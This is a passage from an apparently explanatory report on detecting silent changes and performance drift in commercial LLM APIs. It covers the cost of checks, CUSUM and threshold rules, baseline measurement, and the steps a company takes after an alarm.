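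Cheaper checks can cover more services. Chauvin and colleagues estimated that hourly checks with their method would cost an average of 52 cents per service per year, at the prices of the services they monitored. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* followed 189 services every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. However, its method needs token probabilities.

Faults can also affect only some requests. Chauvin and colleagues cite bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks, although they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. If such a fault halved the match rate on the affected requests, the company's overall rate would fall from 90% to about 83%. Detecting that drop with CUSUM would take roughly 340 questions.

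These procedures depend on a sound baseline. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tried to detect declining performance within long conversations, using rules developed on GPT-4o-mini. On two other models, a CUSUM rule detected drift in only 6 and 1 of 18 drifting conversations. A simpler threshold rule detected it in 11 and 16, but also raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of 12 stable ones. In some of the data, performance began to decline at the first turn, so there was no healthy period from which to set a baseline. The company should therefore measure its baseline during the audit, and again for each new model.

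### What to do after an alarm

Xie suggests that an alarm could trigger recalibration, an audit, human review or the suspension of a feature. The old calibration results may no longer apply, so the company should stop using them to decide which answers to release. It can send more questions to people while it looks for the cause.

If the model's answers to the fixed prompts have changed, the provider has probably altered the model or its settings, and the company needs new labels for the new version. If the answers haven't changed, the company should look at the recent questions and label a sample of them.
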